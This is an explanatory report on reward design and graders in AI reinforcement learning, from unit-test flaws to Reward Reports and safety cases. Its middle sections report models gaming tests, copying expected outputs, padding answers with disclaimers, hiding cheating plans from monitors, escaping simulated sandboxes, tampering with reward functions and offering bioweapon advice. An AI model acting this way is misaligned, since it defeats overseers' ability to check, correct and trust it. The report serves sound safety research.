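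Some graders are ordinary programs. Coding tasks typically use unit tests, which run the model's code on a few inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. When no program can recognise a good answer, a second language model can mark answers against a rubric, like the checklist for medical answers described earlier. Developers can also train a preference model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model described earlier, with the scores of two answers to the same prompt in place of the returns of two drives. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, so equal scores on two different prompts don't mean that the answers are equally good. Designers should therefore test a preference model by comparing answers to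 the same prompt.

### Errors in both directions

A grader can accept bad work or reject good work. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts names, and the unit tests try three lists. Code that stores the three sorted lists and returns the matching one passes without sorting anything. If the tests also expect a particular error message for an empty list, which the instructions never mention, code that sorts correctly will fail unless it happens to produce that message.

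Random errors do limited harm. If a grader rejects a correct answer with probability a and accepts a wrong one with probability b, a model that is right with probability q earns on average

$$q(1-a) + (1-q)\,b.$$

When a and b are both 10%, each extra percentage point of correct answers still raises the average reward by 0.8 points, so learning slows but goes in the right direction. The sorting tests are worse because their errors are systematic, so the model can learn what triggers them.

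An overly strict test can lead a model to learn to cheat. Many developers use *Group-Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the sorting task. Three sort correctly but lack the error message, four are wrong, and one opens the test file and copies the expected outputs, including the message. Only the copied answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average is 1/8. Training then makes copying more likely and correct sorting less likely.

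Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in the company's experience, environments that a model can cheat in, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

Rewards for less tangible qualities can fail in the same way. In February 2026, while training its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic noticed that the model was adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model had also begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training to return to a version from before the habit appeared, and changed the environments.

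The preference test described earlier also works on graders. Before training, a designer can submit a correct solution, a plausible wrong one and a deliberate cheat, and see how each scores. Including at least two correct solutions, written by different people from the instructions alone, is worthwhile because the test's author knows about the error message and will nearly always write a solution that passes.

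This also shows whether the task is possible. Anthropic asks the organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its models to confirm that every challenge has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task often look for a workaround, which may take them outside the permitted scope. The same precaution makes sense in training, where the workaround may also earn a reward.

### How many training environments are faulty?

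Anthropic appears to be the only developer to have published the share of its training environments that it flagged for problems. In April 2026, it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and reviewed the environments. It flagged over 10% for problems that ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

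The figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic gives neither the number of environments nor a breakdown by fault, so the share of environments in which a model could cheat may be much smaller. But the figure excludes any faults the review missed. An environment's effect also depends on how often the model trains on it.

Anthropic has described how the faults built up. It noticed only late in Claude Sonnet 3.7's training that the model tended to cheat, and it began building tools to monitor what models learn during training. These tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during a run. By spring 2026, however, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide each flagged case. Some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

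During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the software behind the environments and introduced a specification every reward has to meet. The teams that owned the environments tested and repaired them, and each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. It admits some flawed environments still get through.

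### What a model learns from cheating

Faulty graders can affect a model's behavior beyond the tasks they grade. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in production training can lead to broader misalignment. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic tested this deliberately by training a model of the same class as its large Opus models on 80 real environments. Models had cheated in some of these environments during actual training runs, and reviewers had found that the others were open to cheating.

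The researchers then put the model in simulated situations, with another language model generating the results of its actions. It tended to break out of the simulated sandbox meant to contain it and to attack simulated computer systems inside and outside the company. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on making bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Before this training, the same model did nothing comparable in the cybersecurity simulations, and neither did several of Anthropic's released models.

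The comparison with the earlier version makes it likely that the training caused the behaviour. But the researchers chose the 80 environments because they were hackable, while the April review flagged only slightly more than a tenth of the normal mix. So the experiment shows what heavy exposure to hackable environments can do, but not how much is too much. Anthropic suspects its remaining faults contributed to incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, though it doesn't think cheating was the only cause.

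*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) offers some independent support. Misalignment scores rose clearly when models began to hack their rewards, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack. This helps rule out reinforcement learning itself as the cause. The link is still a correlation, since the runs without hacking may have differed in other ways.

### Asking for the cheat

One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, leaves the grader unchanged but explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt. For a coding task with weak tests, the developer might add an instruction to hard-code whatever output the tests expect. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation prompting in four settings, each time fine-tuning a model on examples of bad behaviour, without reinforcement learning. The models picked up less of the behaviour than they did without the added request, and learned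 the intended skills about as well.

Asking a model to cheat during training reduces its cheating later, probably because a model that cheats on request is following instructions. Training is then less likely to change how the model behaves in general, and the request is absent when people later use the model.

*Shallow Beliefs* found a similar benefit in reinforcement learning. Models whose training prompts presented hacking as acceptable had misalignment scores very close to those of models that had never learned to hack. The researchers also tried to get the same effect without the prompts by first training a model on synthetic documents that said reward hacking was compatible with being aligned. When questioned directly, the model expressed this belief far more often than the original model did. It also maintained the belief under hostile prompting and in debate, and described its own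 hacking more favourably. But the documents did not prevent the misalignment, so a model's stated view of reward hacking is poor evidence of how learning to hack will affect its alignment.

Inoculation prompting doesn't fix the grader, which still rewards cheating. Misalignment may also persist undetected. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide it, so that a model behaves well until some cue in the context triggers it. A designer who uses inoculation should test the model with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training prompts.

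General testing can miss the problem too. Anthropic says its audits before release did not detect misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. The exercise seems a good choice because it shows what a model does when it can succeed only by cheating.

### Should the grader see the model's reasoning?

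Many language models write a passage of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers monitor it because a model that plans to cheat may write the plan down. Suppose two attempts at the sorting task both copy the expected outputs, but only one mentions this in its reasoning. A grader that reads the reasoning might give that attempt 0 and the other 1. Training would then teach the model to keep copying without mentioning it.

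OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company published this advice on 29 September 2026 in a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning. OpenAI also recommends that software agents and people review the training tasks, and that graders penalise attempts to exploit an environment.

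The last recommendation is riskier than it looks. Suppose an honest attempt at a task passes 20% of the time and earns 1 when it does. A cheat earns 1 unless a monitor catches it, which happens with probability d and costs 1. The cheat's expected reward is

$$(1 - d) - d = 1 - 2d,$$

so honest work pays better only if the monitor catches more than 40% of cheats. On a task with no honest solution, the figure is 50%. A monitor might catch 90% of attempts that copy from the test file but only 5% of those that use some subtler trick. The subtler trick then earns 0.9 on average, and training will favour it over both copying and honest work. Anthropic says that it modified the monitor it uses in training so as not to give the model a reason to evade it, but doesn't explain how.

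Keeping the reasoning away from graders is also hard in practice. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, and traced this to several misconfigurations. OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI thinks the mistake did little harm because graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and because a measure of how well monitors can detect bad behaviour stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.

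Both checks are reasonable, but they measure overall effects. A grader that changed its score only when the reasoning mentioned cheating might barely change the average score and still teach the model to hide its plans. Comparing the grader's scores with and without the reasoning on known cases of cheating would be a more sensitive test.

### What the developers say they do now

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both named their reinforcement learning environments as one source of their recent problems. Anthropic says it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released. By the end of August it had resumed most of the training, with a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape the environment. According to the company, some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

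OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, while it tested its research systems for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. It paused again after a research model briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and runs frontier training without live internet access.

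Much of this is containment, which limits the damage a badly rewarded model can do but doesn't correct the reward, so the model still learns the bad behaviour. The same distinction applies to outside reviews. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. An outside review of a random sample of graders would be just as useful, and probably easier to arrange than it sounds, because the reviewers would need only the tasks, not the model.

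Outsiders can at least measure how often the finished models cheat. The security company Gray Swan gives them 25 scenarios in which they could get a high score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists these results:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
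| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One scenario in 25 would be 4%, so the lowest rate must come from averaging repeated attempts or partial scores. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to be due to chance, but 25 scenarios cover few of the ways a model can cheat, and a developer could score well by training against similar ones. The results also don't show whether better environments, inoculation or something else caused the gap. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. It developed 12 other tests with Nvidia, whose models it also rates.

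### Rewarding the solver and the checker together

The monitor in these examples is fixed, so a model that keeps training will eventually find what the monitor misses. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the monitor as well. A *solver* answers, an *auditor* decides whether to challenge the answer, and each has its own rewards. The idea comes from the economics of crime, where a person weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the penalty.

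In the simplest version, the solver receives $r_A$ for a sound answer and $r_M$ for a bad one that an audit exposes. Without an audit it receives $r_A$ either way. It also gets an extra benefit Ω from every bad answer, which stands for whatever in its other training makes a plausible wrong answer attractive. If the auditor checks a share $p_{\text{audit}}$ of answers, a sound answer beats a bad one by

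$$p_{\text{audit}}\,(r_A - r_M) - \Omega.$$

The auditor receives $r_{\text{catch}}$ for exposing a bad answer, loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ for challenging a sound one, and pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for every check. If a share $p_{\text{align}}$ of answers is sound, a check is worth

$$r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}} - p_{\text{align}}\,(r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}).$$

Neither side has a reason to change when both expressions are zero. Suppose $r_A = 1$, $r_M = -1$ and Ω = 0.5, while a catch scores 1, a false alarm scores −0.5 and each check subtracts 0.1. Both expressions are then zero when 25% of answers are audited and 60% of answers are sound.

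Punishing bad answers more harshly reduces the need for auditing but doesn't make the solver more reliable. If $r_M$ drops from -1 to -4, the balance moves to 10% audited, but the share of sound answers stays at 60%. Changing the auditor's rewards does raise that share, to 90% if false alarms carry no penalty.

Training may never settle at this balance. When nearly all answers are sound, checking costs the auditor more than it earns, so the auditor checks less. Bad answers then start to pay again, and the auditor has a reason to come back. Agarwal and colleagues show that under these conditions no fixed pair of pure strategies is stable, and the mixed balance isn't generally one that training will find. They therefore change the rewards during training, in a loop:

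1. A controller picks one of eight sets of rewards.
2. The solver trains with those rewards while the auditor stays fixed.
3. The auditor trains with the same rewards on new answers from the updated solver.
4. Both try problems kept out of training, and the controller calculates how good the results are for the designer.
5. The controller updates its estimate for that set of rewards, giving older results less weight, and picks again.

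The controller more often picks sets that have performed well, but it keeps trying those whose performance is uncertain. The training rewards can change while the measure of success must stay the same, as in Singh and colleagues' reward design problem. Here, that measure gives each outcome a fixed value.

| Outcome | Value to the designer |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, no challenge | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, auditor catches it | 0.5 |
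| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct answer, auditor challenges it | -0.3 |
| Wrong answer, auditor misses it | -1.0 |

These values don't quite match the stated preferences. Agarwal and colleagues say that abstaining is better than attempting a wrong solution, but a wrong answer that the auditor catches is worth 0.5, while abstaining is worth only 0.1. If the auditor catches a share c of wrong answers, a wrong answer is worth 0.5c - (1 - c) on average, which is more than 0.1 once c exceeds about 73%. Above that rate, a solver that is always wrong would be worth more than one that always abstains. The researchers treat the numbers mainly as an order of preference, but the controller maximises their average, so their sizes also matter. Testing the values on a few hand-made examples before training would have exposed the conflict.

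The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a fairly small language model, as both the solver and the auditor. The solver wrote Python code or abstained. The auditor read the code and either accepted it or wrote one test intended to make it fail. The benchmark's own tests determined whether the code was correct, so any error in those tests would carry over into both models' rewards.

Agarwal and colleagues call a wrong solution a hallucination if the solver submitted it instead of abstaining. The table gives hallucinations as a share of all attempts at held-out problems, including abstentions.

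| Training method | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.619 |
| Solver alone | 0.622 |
| Solver and auditor, simple reward for correctness | 0.608 |
| Solver and auditor, detailed but fixed rewards | 0.598 |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 0.286 |

The reported 52% reduction compares 0.286 with 0.598, the rate for the best alternative. A second test used 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark. The rate there was 0.5675 with changing rewards and 0.8400 with the simple correctness reward, the reported 32% reduction.

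A solver that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of 0, so the rate means little without the number of problems solved. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards solved fewer problems overall than the one trained with the simple reward, though it was right more often than the others when it answered. Judging by the published rates, it gave no complete answer to at least 110 of the 400 problems. It did worse than the untrained model on the designer's own measure because it abstained so much. The value placed on caught errors may be part of the reason, since it favours systems that keep guessing.

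The balance between answering and abstaining is delicate. When the researchers trained a solver alone and gave it a positive reward for abstaining, it abstained on nearly everything, much as a car with a large crash penalty can learn to stay parked. Changing the rewards avoided that collapse, but the researchers trained each method only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

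## What should be recorded, approved and monitored when the agent is deployed?

A reward function can pass every test before release and still lead to bad outcomes in use. Suppose a company tests one self-driving car, which saves two minutes by cutting through a residential street. Residents don't notice one extra car, so a reward function that counts only arrivals and crashes ranks these trips as the stakeholders would. When the company puts 5,000 of these cars on the road, the street jams, and the same reward function now leaves out an outcome that matters.

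Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three kinds of feedback in a deployed system:

- *Control feedback* is the policy's reaction to what it observes, such as braking when a cyclist swerves.
- *Behaviour feedback* changes the policy itself, because the agent or its designers learn from data collected in use.
- *Exogenous feedback* changes the world around the agent, as other people and institutions adapt to it.

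Tests before release mostly cover control feedback. Behaviour feedback can go wrong because the agent's actions determine what data it collects. A car that avoids a difficult junction collects no data there, so retraining can't correct an overestimate of the junction's danger. Pedestrians who learn that the cars always stop may start stepping out in front of them, which is an example of exogenous feedback. Gilbert and colleagues think exogenous feedback is unavoidable in practice, since no designer can write every such reaction into a reward function. Roads and weather also change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

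### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues propose a *Reward Report*, a six-part document that designers update for as long as the system runs.

| Part | What the designers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, the measures they watch but keep out of it, and known reward hacking |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected and how they can contest a decision |
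| Implementation | How they built and weighted the reward, what the agent observes, and how data feed into retraining |
| Evaluation | The tests, how far the results apply to real use, and the required standards |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, what triggers an earlier review, and a log of changes |

The measures kept out of the reward, called *oversight metrics*, are useful because training doesn't push the agent to exploit them. For the car, they might include complaints from people who live along its routes.

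The most detailed example is an imaginary deployment of Project Flow, a traffic-control system, at a motorway exit in California. A central controller recommends speeds to connected cars in order to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Its reward at each step is

$$r(t) = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v(t)| - \alpha \sum_i \max\big(h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0\big).$$

Here v(t) is the speed of the traffic, $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and $h_i(t)$ is the gap in seconds between connected car i and the vehicle ahead. Gaps shorter than $h_{\max}$, which is one second, incur a penalty with weight α = 0.1. A collision ends the episode. The log of changes follows.

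| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | Designers write the first report, from simulation alone |
| January 2021 | The controller starts work on the real road, with a review and retraining every six weeks |
| February 2021 | Performance is below what the simulation predicted, so designers lengthen the simulated stretch from 500 to 800 metres and retrain |
| 1 April 2021 | Officials report that the controller holds back diesel vehicles. They add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but leave the reward alone |
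| 15 May 2021 | Diesel traffic at the exit has fallen significantly. Officials change nothing |
| 12 June 2021 | After residents of a neighbouring city complain about diesel vehicles in their streets, officials call an emergency meeting and set up a task force |

The log helped officials find the cause of the complaints quickly, but they had known about the behaviour for ten weeks. Vehicles had moved to streets that nobody was measuring, so the drop in congestion at the exit in May could have been mistaken for an improvement. An oversight metric for the surrounding streets would have caught this earlier, and so might a rule that every harmful behaviour in the log must be assigned to a named person with a deadline.

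### The minimum problem specification

In the last of their eight checks, Knox and colleagues ask for a record of the reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and step length. For example, the car receives 10 for arriving, -999,990 for crashing and 0 otherwise, without discounting; a trip ends on arrival, at a crash or at midnight; and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. They suspect that papers that omit these details also tend to have worse reward functions, and they think that writing the details down may expose mistakes.

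The Reward Report template has a place for the reward function but no separate entries for the other three items, so designers should add them. The motorway example shows why they are needed, because it describes one-hour episodes with steps of 0.2 seconds but counts 1,800 steps in each instead of 18,000. Anyone who relied on the lower figure would underestimate the returns tenfold.

With the right figure, an outsider can apply the preference test described earlier. If traffic flows at 25 metres per second until a collision half an hour in, the return is 25 × 9,000 = 225,000, ignoring penalties for short gaps. A full hour of slow, safe traffic at 10 metres per second returns 180,000, so the reward function ranks the run with the collision higher. The document contains the information needed to find this flaw, but the template doesn't require anyone to look for it.

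It also seems wise to record any shaping reward, clipping and the learning algorithm's own discount factor.

### Safety cases

A record describes the reward function, while a *safety case* argues that the system is safe enough for a particular use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) adopts a common definition that begins "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". AMLAS is a method for building such arguments for machine learning components. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to reinforcement learning in six stages:

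1. Define the system, where it will operate and what safety requires.
2. Turn those requirements into ones for the learning agent.
3. Plan the training, the developers' tests and an independent verification.
4. Design the reward function, train the agent and log both.
5. Have a separate team verify the agent, using a plan the developers haven't seen.
6. Test the agent inside the complete system and log its errors.

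The log in the last stage stores sequences of steps because a single action may not reveal reward hacking. For instance, a delivery vehicle that has learned to always drive in reverse could endanger its cargo even though no individual movement looks wrong.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. One claim in its safety case is that, on at least 60% of missions, the vehicle will reach its destination before it runs out of energy.

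| Evidence | Missions | Reached the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% |
| Verification, random starting points | 500 | 60.8% |
| Verification, starting near an obstacle | 250 | 57.6% |
| Mathematical model built from recorded missions | 5,000 | 60.4% |

They conclude that the vehicle meets the requirement in general but not near the obstacle, and advise going back to the third stage. But the evidence for both conclusions is weak. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would succeed in at least 60.8% of 500 missions about one time in nine, and one with a true rate of 60% would succeed in 57.6% or fewer of 250 missions about one time in four. If the observed rate stayed at 60.8%, it would take about 10,000 missions to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 60%.

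Another requirement limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 steps per mission. The evidence is an average of 15.5 steps, which doesn't rule out missions far above 20. Missions near the obstacle averaged 23.5 steps, so some of them must have broken the limit. That is a better reason to send the vehicle back than its success rate.

The published reward function also probably contains a sign error. It subtracts a penalty for collisions but lists that penalty as -10, so as printed the vehicle gains 10 for crashing. The code was presumably right, since the vehicle crashed on only 5% to 8% of missions. A reviewer should still calculate returns from the code that will run, not from the formula in the document.

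Imrie and colleagues' claims concern the trained vehicle, and the reward function appears in their argument mainly through the development log. A designer could add a claim about the reward function itself, such as "it accepts no more than one crash in 100,000 trips". The evidence would be the stakeholders' answers about risk and the indifference point, calculated on the longest route after all preprocessing. The designer can check that claim by arithmetic before the car drives. Showing with 95% confidence that the car crashes that rarely would take about 300,000 trips without a crash, so some of the evidence will probably have to come from deployment.

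Other published safety work also starts from hazards. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four clinical hazards for a reinforcement learning system that recommends sepsis treatment. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) builds a safety case for SimLingo, a simulated driving system that uses a camera and follows instructions. One goal of the safety case is that the car accepts safe instructions, partly to avoid too many penalty points. Any mistake in how those points are awarded also affects a safety case that relies on them.

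In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) propose a test for industrial processes that results in a decision to deploy, not deploy or abstain. A conventional controller serves as the fallback. In simulations of papermaking and a chemical plant, the method's false-go rate, which measures approvals it should not have given, was 4.4%. Abstaining would suit Imrie and colleagues' vehicle, whose results were too close to the limit to settle the claim.

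### Release decisions

None of these proposals alone gives a full set of rules for releasing an agent. In the next table, the middle column comes from Gilbert and colleagues' motorway example and Imrie and colleagues' method. The right-hand column contains inferences about the car.

| Decision | Published proposals | Inferred rule for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a reward change? | Stakeholders agree the reward's parameters, and city departments can contest performance every six weeks | Stakeholders approve changes to the true reward; developers may change the shaping reward, but somebody outside their team approves each release |
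| What evidence is required? | General and targeted tests by a separate team | The same, plus a complete specification, repeated preference tests and new indifference points |
| What is monitored? | Oversight metrics and the sequences that lead to failures | Near misses, complaints away from the route, and the true return compared with its predicted value |
| What triggers a review? | A collision or near miss, a shift in the metrics, new kinds of vehicle, a new law, or behaviour that differs from the record | Any of these, and any large change in fleet size |
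| What triggers withdrawal? | Officials may return to an earlier specification | Four crashes within 100,000 trips, or one crash that the reward function turns out to encourage |

Evidence should come from the specific agent and deployment being assessed. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a ledger in which evidence from one deployment can't be used for another. This rule is strict, but a car tested in a dry city may well fail in a snowy one. By the same reasoning, a retrained policy needs new tests even if its reward function hasn't changed.

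A company can also release the agent gradually. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends shadow and canary rollouts. In a shadow rollout, the new policy proposes actions while the old one drives, and in a canary rollout, the new policy drives a few cars. Both can reveal ordinary errors, but neither would have revealed the jammed street, because nobody reacts to a policy that isn't driving and a few cars can't fill a road. The company should therefore enlarge the fleet in steps and look for exogenous feedback after each step.

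The threshold of four crashes is a compromise between false alarms and missed failures. If the cars crash exactly as often as the stakeholders accept, one crash in 100,000 trips, they will reach the threshold by chance about 2% of the time. Cars that crash twice as often will reach it only 14% of the time, and cars that crash ten times as often about 99% of the time. Near misses matter because crash counts reliably detect only gross failures. Withdrawal also needs a safe fallback, since a car that is on a motorway at the time has to be able to pull over.

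After withdrawing the cars, the designer can use the loophole test described earlier to decide whether the reward function needs redesigning.

### Do records change decisions?

One objection is that people will fill in the forms and carry on as before. The paperwork can also be heavy. The original AMLAS process results in 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system.

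Gilbert and colleagues' own examples partly support the objection. Their report on BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot, leaves the fields on measurement and engineering tricks blank. Meta had not published how often it would retrain the model, and by January 2023 its team had not specified what would trigger a review. Outsiders can at least see from the gaps what to ask Meta about. The omission in their report on the film recommendation site MovieLens is more telling. In version 4.0, the site began to rank films partly by popularity instead of by predicted rating alone. The log entry for that version covers the new interface, the rating stars and the source of the film posters, but not the change to the reward.

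A safety case can also encourage people to confirm what they already believe. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern and replaces claims with questions that need supporting evidence. Three experts tried the questions on their own drone and ground-vehicle projects. The questions don't help much if nobody checks the answers. One expert was asked whether the system could detect unfamiliar situations, admitted to having no complete answer, and then assumed that a suitable detector was already on board. The published table still marks that question with a tick.

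There is little evidence that such records improve decisions. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) presents Reward Reports as an example of documentation that continues after deployment, which shows interest in the reports but not that they work. In Imrie and colleagues' example, the evidence did change the decision, but the vehicle was simulated, so no one lost money when it was late. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that outside bodies use the reports in audits and lawsuits, and that public authorities certify algorithm designers much as they certify civil engineers. These measures would give companies a reason to take the reports seriously.

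A company could also require the record before the car can operate, much as Anthropic requires a certificate before a repaired environment returns to training. The car's software could be set to load a policy only if an approved record lists that exact policy and reward function, and crossing a withdrawal threshold could automatically stop new trips. The company could then count how many releases its reviews had delayed, changed or stopped. If the count is still zero after 50 releases, the reviews are probably a formality.
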